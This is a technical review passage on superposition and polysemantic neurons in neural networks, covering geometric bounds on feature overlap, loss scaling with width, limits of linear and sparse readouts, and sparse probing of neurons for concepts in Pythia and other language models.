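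With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, we should expect about $n^2/4m$ polysemantic neurons. There are about $n^2/2$ pairs of features. The two features in a pair align most with the same neuron with probability $1/m$, and in half of those cases their signs are opposite. For 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a network of 256 neurons and four in a network of 4,096. Experiments over this range of sizes agreed well with the formula. Reducing the expected number to one would take about 16,000 neurons. The report suggests a method that would need fewer neurons but had not been tried: copy a polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their inputs, and train further in the hope that each copy comes to represent one feature.

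A reader of the report raised the serious objection that the training data contained only one feature at a time, so two features on one neuron could never collide. If features sometimes appeared together, sharing a neuron would increase the loss, and the reader predicted that most or all of the mixing would disappear. The authors agreed that the result depends on this assumption, but argued that most pairs of unrelated features very rarely occur together. The two-feature case supports both sides. Sharing a neuron adds $2p^2$ to the loss, so it is worse than using a spare neuron when one is available, but at $p = 0.001$ the difference is two parts in a million, which gives training only a weak signal.

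The experiments by Jermyn and colleagues also bear on the objection, because their inputs contained eight features on average and mixed neurons still persisted at low learning rates. But those neurons responded to most features, rather than to two that shared a neuron by chance. They are therefore evidence that mixing can persist when features occur together, but not that chance overlap causes it. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in large networks is incidental.

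### What room alone can guarantee

A layer with fewer dimensions than useful features cannot give each feature its own dimension, but it does not have to mix features together. When features occur often in the inputs, the toy networks drop some of them, and each neuron represents only one of the rest. A small network can therefore look easy to interpret because it represents fewer features, and a concept that seems hidden in it may be absent.

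A network with enough neurons can give each feature its own neuron, but training may not find that arrangement. The starting biases, the learning rate and the random initial weights all affect whether it does. In the experiments of Jermyn and colleagues, the loss on the main task did not show whether training had found it. The research note *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* adds that neurons can also seem to represent several features because the network encodes a feature nonlinearly, and adding neurons would not necessarily change that.

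Whether bigger networks are more interpretable also depends on whether one counts monosemantic neurons or measures their share of all neurons. In Jermyn and colleagues' networks, the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising past 512, but their share peaked when there was about one neuron per feature. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that longer training would have raised the share in the largest networks. The higher count helps a researcher who is looking for one particular feature, but a researcher who picks neurons at random and tries to explain them will find that a smaller share are monosemantic.

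## How a layer's width limits what it can hold

Geometry sets some limits on a layer regardless of how training arranges the features. If a layer represents more features, $n$, than it has dimensions, $m$, some of their directions must overlap. The minimum overlap depends mostly on the width. The number of features the layer can hold despite this overlap depends on how many are active at once, how they are read back, and whether the layer only passes them along or has to compute them.

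### The least possible overlap

Suppose every direction has length 1, and measure the overlap of two directions by their dot product, $w_i \cdot w_j$. Put all $n^2$ dot products into a square table, $W^TW$. Each diagonal entry is 1, so the diagonal adds up to $n$. Because the directions lie in only $m$ dimensions, the table has at most $m$ nonzero eigenvalues, which also add up to $n$. The squares of the entries have the same total as the squares of the eigenvalues, and this total is smallest when all $m$ eigenvalues equal $n/m$, which makes it $n^2/m$. Subtracting the $n$ ones on the diagonal and dividing by the $n(n-1)$ other entries gives the lowest possible average squared overlap. The largest overlap cannot be smaller than the square root of that average:

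$$\max_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}.$$

This is the Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974 in work on signals. For three directions in a plane, the bound is 0.5, the size of the overlap between directions 120 degrees apart. For five, it is 0.61. A regular pentagon has the lowest possible average squared overlap, 0.375, but its overlaps are 0.31 and 0.81 in size, so the largest is well above the bound. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) explains that a set of directions reaches the bound exactly when its average squared overlap is the lowest possible and all its overlaps are equal in size.

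When features far outnumber dimensions, the bound is close to $1/\sqrt{m}$. Random directions have an average squared overlap of exactly $1/m$, which is almost as low as any arrangement could achieve. Their typical overlap is about 0.036 at width 768 (the smallest GPT-2 model) and about 0.016 at width 4,096 (Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream).

The number of features hardly affects these figures. At width 768, the bound is 0.026 for 1,536 features and 0.036 for a million. The bound therefore sets no maximum number of features, and to estimate how many fit, we have to decide how large an overlap is acceptable. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a standard argument about random directions to show that $n$ directions can be chosen so that no two overlap by more than $\mu$ if the width is more than about $(4/\mu^2)\ln n$. With a limit of 0.1,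 this guarantees room for about 28,000 directions at width 4,096 and, because doubling the width squares the guaranteed number, about 780 million at width 8,192.

### How loss falls as layers widen

If overlap causes errors, and wider layers have less of it, a network's loss should fall predictably as its layers widen. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested this in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, using the ReLU autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues. Feature $i$, in order of frequency, was active with probability $p_i$ and, when active, took a random value between 0 and 2. In the main experiments, inputs had one active feature on average.

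Liu and colleagues used weight decay to control how many features the network represented. Ordinary weight decay shrinks every feature's direction a little at each training step, so only features that appear often enough to counteract the shrinkage keep a direction. They also used negative settings, which push every direction towards length 1, so rare features keep theirs too. After training, most directions had a length near 0 or near 1, and they counted a feature as represented if its direction was longer than 1/2. With strong weight decay, the network represented about as many features as it had dimensions, which they call weak superposition. With little or negative weight decay, it represented nearly all of the features, which they call strong superposition. The main experiments used 1,000 features and six widths from 10 to 100, and combined ten weight decay settings with 17 patterns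 of feature frequency. A further set used 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024.

Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features that the network drops. If it represents the $m$ most frequent ones perfectly, the loss is approximately

$$L \approx \tfrac{4}{3} \sum_{i > m} p_i,$$

where 4/3 is the average square of an active feature's value. How quickly this sum falls depends on the data. If the frequencies follow a power law, $p_i \propto 1/i^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ above 1, the loss falls as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$. At $\alpha = 1.5$, for example, doubling the width divides the loss by only 1.4. If the frequencies follow some other pattern, the loss need not follow a power law at all. The trained networks matched these predictions closely.

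Under strong superposition, the network drops few features or none, and the loss comes from interference. The squared error is proportional to the squared overlap, which averages about $1/m$, so doubling the width should halve the loss. In the networks with 10,240 features, the loss fell as $1/m^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ was 1.01 when the feature frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 when they followed a power law, and 0.89 when they fell linearly. These losses were much lower than those under weak superposition at the same width.

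The $1/m$ rule fails when a few features are far more common than the rest. When feature frequencies followed a steep power law, the loss fell roughly as $1/m^{2(\alpha - 1)}$, which is faster than $1/m$ once $\alpha$ exceeds 1.5. Liu and colleagues could not solve the model exactly in this case, but the weights suggest a reason. The roughly $m^2/2$ most frequent features had longer vectors, and their directions were more evenly spaced than random ones. That number is close to $m(m+1)/2$, the maximum number of directions that can all overlap equally in $m$ dimensions. If these features cause little error, most of the loss comes from the rarer ones, and it falls quickly with width because the group of frequent features grows with the square of the width.

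In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks with 400 identical features, wider layers used the added dimensions to represent features that narrower ones had dropped. In Liu and colleagues' strong regime, however, there are few dropped features left to add, so extra width mainly reduces interference among existing features. A wider model could therefore contain concepts that a narrower one lacks, or it could contain the same concepts in a form that is easier to read.

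### The test on language models

Liu and colleagues argue that language models are in the strong regime. They examined four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters: Meta's OPT, OpenAI's GPT-2, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and EleutherAI's Pythia. They treated each token in a model's vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the language model head, the final matrix that turns the residual stream into a score for every next token. The models have vocabularies of more than fifty thousand tokens and residual streams of at most a few thousand dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. In all four families, the average squared overlap was roughly $1/m$.

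They then measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted the formula

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{a}} + L_0,$$

where $L_0$ is the part of the loss that does not depend on size, including the error that remains because text is partly unpredictable. The fitted exponent $a$ was 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind, implied a similar exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are close to the toy model's prediction of 1.

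This striking match is weaker evidence than it looks. Random directions would give an average squared overlap of $1/m$, so an untrained output matrix would show it too. The exponent is stronger evidence, but wider models usually also have more layers, and some of the loss must come from how those layers process text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the losses from width and depth may fall at similar rates because designers balance the two, but they did not measure these losses separately. Shi and colleagues conclude that the match is a reason to test whether interference predicts how the loss changes when width or feature statistics change.

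Using tokens as the features also limits what we can learn about concepts from the test. The output matrix has a row for a token such as "Paris" but none for a concept such as "this text is in French." The test also doesn't cover the MLP neurons or the residual stream in the middle of the model, where researchers look for most concepts. If tokens were the only features that mattered, the loss due to width would vanish once the width reached the size of the vocabulary. Liu and colleagues expect the trend to continue past that width if language has more independent features than the vocabulary has tokens.

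### Typical inputs and worst cases

A small overlap between two features can still cause trouble when many features are active, because each one adds interference. If the directions are random and $k$ features are active at strength 1, their contributions have random signs and partly cancel. Measuring one feature's strength by taking the dot product with its direction then gives a typical error of about $\sqrt{k/m}$, where $m$ is the layer's width. With 20 active features, this is 0.16 at width 768 and 0.07 at width 4,096.

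Now suppose the layer stores a million features, and we count a feature as present whenever its reading is above 0.5. At width 4,096, we would almost always classify all million correctly. At width 768, we would get about a thousand false alarms on each input, along with the 20 features that are present. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would cut the false alarms to about seven, but we would miss most features that were active at half strength.

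Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, turns this kind of estimate into a guarantee. If the directions are random and there is no other noise, the readings of all $n$ features are within $\varepsilon$ of their true values with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that

$$m \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

When 20 out of a million features are active, keeping the error below 0.5 with 99 percent probability requires about 3,060 dimensions. The required number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of active features, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features.

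The guarantee applies to a set of active features chosen without regard to their directions. Other sets can cause much larger errors. For example, a layer of width 4,096 might represent a million features with random directions. If one feature is absent but the 20 others that overlap with it most in the positive direction are all active, its reading will be about 1.4, which is higher than if it were present alone. Such a combination would almost never arise by chance, but features in real text do not occur independently, and training does not place their directions at random.

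### What one linear map can read

Garg and colleagues asked how wide a layer must be for one fixed linear map to read every feature correctly on every input with at most $k$ active features. One way to ensure correct readings is to keep every overlap below $\varepsilon/k$, so that $k$ of them add up to an error of less than $\varepsilon$. The argument about random directions shows that a width proportional to $k^2 \log n$ is enough to keep the overlaps this small.

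They also proved that no linear method can do much better. This is harder to show because the best direction for reading a feature may differ from the direction along which the network stores it. Suppose a layer stores "cat" and "happy" along overlapping directions. A probe for "cat" can still read it without error if the probe is perpendicular to the direction for "happy". With enough features and dimensions, all the stored directions can even be nearly parallel while a different set of directions reads each feature accurately. This is no longer possible if the stored directions and the probes all have length close to 1. Without that restriction, two stored features may overlap heavily and still be easy to tell apart.

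The proof therefore uses the interference between each feature and every other feature's probe. If the layer is too narrow, a theorem by Noga Alon implies that any sufficiently large group of features contains at least one pair with interference above $\varepsilon/k$. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and lines, then implies that there are many such pairs. At least one probe must pick up this much interference from each of $2k$ other features, and for at least $k$ of them the interference has the same sign. When those $k$ features are active together, the error exceeds $\varepsilon$. The width must therefore be at least proportional to $(k^2/\log k)\log(n/k)$, which grows almost as fast as the square of the number of active features.

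Adding a bias and a ReLU to the linear map does not change this rate. The toy ReLU readout worked well at recovering two features from one dimension only because the two were rarely present together, whereas Garg and colleagues require a readout to work on every allowed input. This difference also matters for the ReLU readout that Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied, where features are either on or off. With suitable directions, it can identify a number of active features proportional to $m/\log n$ on most random inputs, but they guarantee only about $\sqrt{m}$ for every possible input.

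### Reading all the features together

A linear probe reads one feature and treats the others as noise, whereas sparse optimisation estimates all the features together. Basis pursuit finds the list of feature strengths that would produce the observed activations and whose absolute values have the smallest sum. Matching pursuit finds the feature with the strongest reading, subtracts its contribution from the activations and repeats. If the feature is correctly identified, subtracting it also removes the interference it was causing.

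Classical results by Candès, Tao and Donoho show that basis pursuit can exactly recover every input with at most $k$ active features at a width proportional to only $k\log(n/k)$, if the directions meet certain conditions, as suitable random ones do. The table compares the methods for 20 active features out of a million, using natural logarithms and omitting constants.

| Readout | Inputs covered | Growth of required width | Value for $k=20$, $n=1{,}000{,}000$ |
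|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Every input | Between $(k^2/\log k)\log(n/k)$ and $k^2\log n$ | 1,400 to 5,500 |
| One linear map, random directions | Typical inputs | $k\log n$ | 280 |
| Sparse optimisation | Every input | $k\log(n/k)$ | 220 |

These values are not the widths a real layer would need. With the constants in Vompa's guarantee, 280 becomes about 3,060. With those in the construction by Garg and colleagues and an error limit of 0.5, 5,500 becomes about 88,000. The table is useful mainly for showing how the requirements grow. Doubling the number of active features nearly quadruples the width a linear map needs to cover every input, but slightly less than doubles the width sparse optimisation needs.

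The gap between these methods is another reason a failed linear probe does not show that a feature is absent. The layer may store the feature accurately enough for sparse optimisation to recover it, but with too much interference for a linear map. A linear probe could also miss a feature in a narrow model and find it in a wide one, even if both models store it. How much the extra width helps depends on the ratio $k/m$, so a model five times as wide brings no improvement if it also represents five times as many active features.

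Sparse optimisation can't easily replace a probe, because it needs the directions of all the features, and nobody has a complete list of these for a language model. A linear probe is also informative when it fails, because if no linear map followed by a nonlinearity can isolate a feature, no single neuron in the next layer can isolate it either. The network might still recover the feature over several layers. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out iterative sparse decoding, but this doesn't show whether trained ones do. The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder takes only one step of this decoding, so it too can miss features that a slower method would recover.

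### Storing features and computing them

Besides preserving the features they are given, networks have to compute new ones, such as "this text is in French and about food" from separate features for the language and the subject. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing features can take far more neurons than storing them. If only a few features are active at once, a layer can store $n$ of them with a number of neurons proportional to $\log n$. Computing $n$ features takes at least about $\sqrt{n \log n}$ neurons for the tasks they studied, which include combining pairs of features with a logical AND and rearranging a list of features.

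Rearranging features shows the reason most simply. A million features can be put in 1,000,000! different orders, and a network that can learn any of them needs a different setting of its parameters for each. Specifying one order takes about 18.5 million bits. At eight bits per weight, a square weight matrix needs at least 1,500 rows and columns to hold that many bits. Ignoring constant factors, storing a million features takes about 14 neurons and computing them takes about 3,700. Allowing the network to make some mistakes does not remove the requirement. Adler and Shavit also designed a network that computes any chosen list of pairwise ANDs with about $\sqrt{n}\log n$ neurons, so the lower limit can't be raised much.

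A layer of $m$ neurons can store a number of features that grows exponentially with $m$, but it can compute only about $m^2/\log m$. Its activations may therefore contain many more features than it could have computed, with the rest coming from earlier layers. Doubling the width lets a layer compute slightly less than four times as many features, which is close to the growth in its number of parameters. For this reason, Adler and Shavit consider the parameter count a good estimate of how many features a network computes.

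This limit applies to an architecture that must be able to perform any task in a large family once its weights are set. It assumes a fixed number of layers and bits per weight. A network built for one task may need fewer neurons. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues that makes every pairwise AND of its inputs available at once. Each neuron receives a random selection of the input features and has a bias of −1, so it fires only if at least two of them are present. Averaging the neurons that receive both A and B gives a readout of "A and B". Hänni and colleagues also showed that suitable random networks make all these combinations readable without any training. A successful probe for "French and about food" may therefore pick up a combination that the network never learned to compute and does not use.

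Training may not lead neurons to share computation in this way, and researchers have disagreed about whether it did in one small network. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 rarely active inputs. The network had a lower loss than one that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the others, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons. They called this "compressed computation" because they suspected that it might differ from computation in superposition. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the network's design had in effect mixed a little of the other inputs into each target output. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim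 (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, also trained without the mixing, but they penalised the fourth power of the error instead of its square. With squared error, one error of size 1 adds as much to the loss as a hundred errors of size 0.1. With the fourth power it adds a hundred times as much as they do, so ignoring a function is penalised far more heavily than making many small errors. Their network computed all 100 functions about equally well, using five to seven neurons for each function and each neuron for ten to twelve functions. When they moved one function's activation values onto another function's neurons, the second function's output became the largest in every pair they tested. The network's outputs were systematically too small, but its 50 neurons had learned to approximate 100 functions. When trained with squared error,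 the same network learned half of the functions and ignored the rest.

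## Searching seven language models for the neurons behind a hundred concepts

The 50-neuron network had 100 known functions to check, but a search in a language model usually starts from concepts that people can name and label. Gurnee and colleagues searched for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, which EleutherAI had trained on the same text in the same order. The features fell into ten collections: the language of European Parliament speeches, the programming language of source files, the type of source a document came from, parts of speech, grammatical relations, finer grammatical properties such as tense, visible properties such as capital letters, 21 two-word phrases, elements of scientific papers written in LaTeX, and facts about people, such as their occupation.

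### How a sparse probe picks out neurons

To search for a feature such as "this text is in French", the researchers start with passages labeled yes or no for that feature. They run each passage through the model and record the activation of every neuron in a layer. For a property of a single word, such as being a verb, they use the activations at that word. Being in French is a property of the whole passage, so they average each neuron's activation over all the passage's tokens.

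They must then choose at most k neurons for the probe to use. Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical, because a layer of the smallest Pythia model has 2,048 neurons, which form 1.4 billion sets of three. The simplest shortcut scores each neuron alone. If a neuron's average activation is 2.1 on French passages and 0.1 on the others, its score is the difference, 2.0, and the probe gets the k neurons with the largest differences. Another method, adaptive thresholding, trains a probe on many neurons together, keeps those with the largest weights, retrains on them, and repeats with fewer each time. For small k, Gurnee and colleagues also used an algorithm that can prove that no other set of k neurons would fit the training data better.

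The guarantee is limited because, to save computing time, they gave this algorithm only the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences and stopped it after a minute, often before it had finished. A neuron that is useful only in combination with others might not be among the 50.

The last step is to train a new classifier on the chosen neurons alone. It is a logistic regression, which turns their activations $a_1, \dots, a_k$ into a probability:

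$$P(\text{French}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c + w_1 a_1 + \dots + w_k a_k)}}.$$

Training sets the weights $w_i$ and the constant $c$. The classifier then labels passages that it has not seen. Precision is the share of the passages it labels French that really are French, and recall is the share of the French passages that it labels French. The F1 score combines them and is high only if both are high:

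$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The table gives average scores over all models and features, using the best layer for each.

| How the neurons were chosen | F1, one neuron | F1, eight neurons | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Largest mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Largest weights in a probe on all neurons | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
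| Optimal search | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The crude score does almost as well as the compute-intensive search. A probe on eight random neurons reaches 0.755, so a result of 0.755 is not evidence that a layer has neurons for the feature. Researchers have since used sparse probes on other components, including the latents of sparse autoencoders in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025).

Precision and recall are also useful separately, because they can show that a label is too narrow or too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses the example of a neuron for pets. Suppose there are six pictures of animals, and the neuron fires on the three that show pets, two dogs and a cat. With the label "dog", recall is 1 and precision is 2/3. With the label "animal", precision is 1 and recall is 1/2. Recall alone would therefore accept "dog", and precision alone would accept "animal". (The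 paper treats the label as the prediction, so its two terms are the other way round.)

Gurnee and colleagues found both patterns among verb neurons in the largest model. One neuron fired on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. Another fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones, so neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category.

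### Three neurons for "social security"

The 21 phrases in the study, such as "prime factors" and "social security", mean something different from their separate words. The dataset for each phrase had 2,000 short passages ending with the phrase, 4,000 ending with its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending with its second word preceded by a different word. A probe therefore could not succeed by detecting "social" or "security" alone. Even so, many single neurons in the early layers distinguished the phrase from the other word pairs almost perfectly.

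The same neurons fired on many unrelated phrases in a much larger body of text. One neuron in the smallest model fired on "prime factors" and on "International Coven", the beginning of a longer name. In a search of ten billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe", so someone who looked only at those 20 examples would take the neuron for a detector of that word fragment.

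For "social security", Gurnee and colleagues picked out three neurons in one early layer. Each fires on the phrase and mostly doesn't fire when only one of the two words is present. But each also fires on other text, sometimes more strongly than on "social security", so no threshold on a single neuron isolates the phrase. Adding the three activations makes it much easier to isolate. Suppose each neuron has an activation of 1 on "social security" and up to 1.8 on some other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of the three. The sum is then 3 for "social security" and at most 1.8 for anything else. The real activations were less tidy, but their sum separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed.

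They presented this as the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model. Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition, so they also argued that there must be more features than neurons, since GPT-3 has roughly five million neurons and probably stores information about more people than that. The 50 best single neurons for detecting each phrase also outperformed the 50 best random mixtures of neurons, so the phrases are unlikely to be represented along arbitrary directions that a few neurons happen to pick up. The evidence for a sparse, shared code is strong, but the argument for superposition still depends on a plausible guess about the number of features.

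Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, repeated the test with 1,500 word pairs in newer models. They scored probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. In each of the first six layers of Google's Gemma 3 4B, probes using one neuron scored between 0.85 and 0.89 on average, and probes using eight neurons scored at least 0.98. The text that most strongly activated the best single neuron contained the word pair in 0.0 percent of cases for Gemma and 0.6 percent for Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B, compared with 75.6 percent for entries in a learned dictionary for Gemma. So neurons in these models can identify a phrase accurately even though almost none is dedicated to it.

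### Why word sequences can share neurons

Only one two-word sequence can end at a given token, so although a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, a layer never has to represent two of them at the same position. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference between features A and B. In alternating interference, B is present and makes an absent A look slightly present, an error that a threshold can remove. In simultaneous interference, both are present, and the network has to tell this apart from a stronger A alone. This is much harder, because a medium and a high reading must count as the same. Word sequences therefore never cause simultaneous interference. Elhage and colleagues note that the densest codes, in which every neuron takes part in representing every item, make the most sense when items never occur together.

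Phrases are also easy to detect sharply. A neuron can add a signal for "the previous token was social" to one for "this token is security", and a negative bias can keep it from firing unless both are present. But to detect French, a network has to accumulate evidence from many words. A weak signal may mean the text is probably French, so the network cannot discard it as interference.

A small construction shows what this kind of sharing requires of the weights. Place $n$ mutually exclusive features at equal angles around a circle of radius $\alpha$, and read them back with a ReLU and a bias $b$. The feature that is present should read exactly 1 and its neighbours on the circle exactly 0, which requires

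$$\alpha^2\left(1 - \cos\frac{2\pi}{n}\right) = 1, \qquad b = -\alpha^2 \cos\frac{2\pi}{n}.$$

For five features, $\alpha$ is about 1.2 and $b$ about −0.45. For a hundred, $\alpha$ is about 22.5 and $b$ about −506. In principle, two dimensions can hold any number of such features if the weights are large enough and the biases negative enough.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for this pattern by multiplying the length of each neuron's input weights by its bias. In all seven models, the early layers stood out for their large input weights and large negative biases. They concluded that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest.

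This fingerprint only suggests superposition, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that something else could have produced it. The construction has one readout neuron for every feature, so it describes neurons reading from a crowded residual stream, not a layer with fewer neurons than features. In the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, moderately negative biases even occurred with monosemantic neurons. The weights are therefore better evidence of what the early neurons read than of how many meanings each neuron has.

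### Neurons for French, Go code and patents

Features that describe a whole passage should be less suited to sharing neurons than phrases are. The language of a text affects the prediction of almost every token, and it can occur alongside other features of the passage, such as its subject. Gurnee and colleagues therefore expected such context features to have their own neurons, and they found good candidates, mostly in the middle layers. One fires on French, another on code in the Go programming language, and a third on documents from the US Patent Office.

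The probe used activations averaged over whole passages, so a "French" neuron might have responded only to French nouns. The researchers ruled this out by recording the neuron's activation on every token. Such neurons may help later layers use context to interpret a word. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", for example, but the Go neuron fires on it only when the surrounding code is in Go. Setting a context neuron to zero made the model worse at predicting text of the matching kind and hardly affected other text. The size of this effect varied greatly with model size.

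*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) explains more about one such neuron, which responds to German in the smallest Pythia model. When it fires, it directly raises the probability of common German tokens and also enables certain neurons in later layers to recognise and complete German phrases. Fixing the neuron at its average activation on English text raised the model's loss on German by more than 10 percent.

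The same study shows that a neuron's probe score is a poor guide to its importance. Quirke and colleagues probed copies of the model saved during training and found 229 neurons that, in at least one copy, distinguished German from English with an F1 of at least 0.85. Ablating most of them had no noticeable effect. Even the important neuron became good at detecting German long before the model relied on it heavily. Its F1 had reached 0.9 by the 13th saved copy, but ablating it raised the loss by only 0.4 percent in the 20th copy, compared with over 10 percent in the 100th.

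Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons are monosemantic but do not claim to have proved it. One difficulty is deciding what counts as French or as code. The French neuron also fires on French names in texts in other languages, and many of the code neurons don't fire on comments inside the code. These could be errors, or the neurons' features could differ slightly from the labels.

The other difficulty is that a second meaning may be very rare. If a neuron also responds to something that occurs once in ten million tokens, a random sample of a million tokens has about a 10 percent chance of containing it. A list of the neuron's strongest activations will miss it too, unless the neuron responds to it more strongly than to French. Gurnee and colleagues recommend looking at the strongest activations in text collections that should contain little French, but no number of these checks can rule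 out every other meaning.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used similar probes to test 12 models for 58 concepts. Single neurons in mixture-of-experts models often had nearly perfect F1 scores, while those in ordinary models did worse. Herbst and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion, taking a high score from one neuron as a sign that the neuron is monosemantic. But Gurnee and colleagues' phrase neurons also had nearly perfect scores, even though those neurons were highly polysemantic. The comparison also favours mixture-of-experts models. Herbst and colleagues trained separate probes for every expert and kept the best, which gave these models many more chances of a high score. They also probed each expert only on the tokens that the model had routed to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted.

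Shabalin and Piotrowski's stricter check gives their conclusion some support. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, the text that most strongly activated the chosen neuron contained the word pair in only 20.1 percent of cases, but this is far above the rate in the ordinary models.

### What the choice of examples can hide

A probe learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones. To find a "politician" neuron, a researcher might use politicians' names as positive examples and other people's names as negative ones. The probe could then select a neuron that responds to anything political, including the name of a party. If the negative examples are random words instead, it could select a neuron that responds to people in general. The best negative examples share everything with the positive ones except the feature of interest, but choosing them requires some idea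 of what else the neuron might respond to.

When the negative examples are chosen at random, a neuron can score well on a concept and still fire mostly on other text. One neuron for the titles of scientific papers had an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations in the data. For example, if a neuron fires on every title token and on 1 percent of all other tokens, 99 percent of its activations will be on titles in a test with equal numbers of each. In ordinary text where titles make up only 1 percent of tokens, that figure falls to about half. The scientific-title neuron's other activations were on section titles, so it had a sensible meaning that was broader than its label.

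Concepts that tend to occur together cause a similar problem. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how serious it is by generating sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and topic, and controlling how often, for example, positive sentiment went with science. Linear probes on two language models identified the concepts about equally well until the correlation in the probes' training data reached about 0.5, then did worse. Probing data therefore need not be perfectly balanced, at least for four simple concepts in artificial sentences.

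Better sampling can partly solve the problem of misleading top-activating examples. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten excerpts that activated one neuron and ten that activated another, and asked it which neuron a further excerpt belonged to. When the excerpts came from the strongest activations, the model was about as accurate on neurons as on entries from a learned dictionary. When they came from the whole range of activations, it was clearly less accurate on neurons than on dictionary entries, so the strongest activations had made the neurons look cleaner than they were.

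As another check, Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation separately for every token in the vocabulary. They found that neurons for particular kinds of athlete were mostly neurons for the sport itself, and that the supposed ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. They also calculated which output tokens a neuron makes more likely. Neurons that fire at the end of a sentence favour capitalised words such as "However", but also a few lowercase ones such as "amazon" and "wordpress", which can follow a full stop in a web address. The label "end of sentence" doesn't cover that use.

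### Superposition or composition

Suppose a probe for "living female soccer player" fails with one neuron and succeeds with three. This is the same pattern as with "social security", but there is a simpler explanation. The network might have one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer. All three would fire for such a player, though the network would have no separate feature for the combination. Olah calls this composition. Gurnee and colleagues found individual neurons in the largest model that indicated a person's sex and whether they were alive.

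Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, separates composition from superposition with an example about coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes, a layer could have 16 neurons, one for each combination, or eight, one for each colour and one for each shape. It could also have just four, with each coloured shape assigned its own on-off pattern, like a binary number. The eight-neuron and four-neuron codes both spread an object over several neurons. The eight-neuron code uses the same neuron for "red" whatever the shape, but in the four-neuron code a linear probe generally cannot pick out a colour, and the layer can represent only one object at a time.

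The two strategies compete for the same patterns. Ten on-off neurons have 1,024 possible patterns, and ten features that can occur in any combination need all of them. If only one item is ever present, the layer can represent 1,024 items, one per pattern. Word sequences are close to this second case. When features can combine but few do so at once, many patterns go unused, and a network can use them to add some superposition to a compositional code.

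A probe can also find a concept that has no feature of its own in the layer. In the 16-neuron code, a probe for "red" succeeds by adding up the four neurons for red shapes. An "athlete" probe might similarly combine separate neurons for different sports. This case is fairly easy to recognise, because only one of the neurons fires for most athletes. Composition is harder to tell apart from superposition, since all the neurons fire together in both. The best clue is what each neuron responds to when the others are silent. A soccer neuron fires on other text about soccer, while a "social security" neuron fires on phrases that seem unrelated. A person still has to judge whether the phrases are related, and can miss a hidden connection, as Cammarata's example of the "do it yourself" neuron shows.

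### From reading a concept to changing it

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that accurately indicated facts about people, but could not show that the models used these neurons. Ablating single neurons for a person's sex, occupation or whether the person was alive had very little effect on how the models answered questions about these facts. Other neurons may have carried the same information, or the model may have worked out the fact earlier. Sparse probes are poor at revealing redundant neurons, because once a probe includes one neuron, a second with the same information adds nothing. Researchers can look for redundant neurons by removing the selected ones and probing again.

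Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, found similar redundancy in BERT, an older language model from Google. From 9,216 activation coordinates, they selected fewer than 100 that helped distinguish human writing from the output of a particular AI model. They used a separate probe on all 9,216 coordinates as the detector. Replacing the selected values with their averages barely reduced the detector's accuracy. Copying the selected values from AI-written texts into the activations for human texts changed its classification in only 1 to 8 percent of cases, though this was 10 to 16 times as often as copying the same number of random coordinates. The researchers edited the detector's input directly, so the experiment shows which coordinates the detector relies on, but not which ones BERT itself uses.

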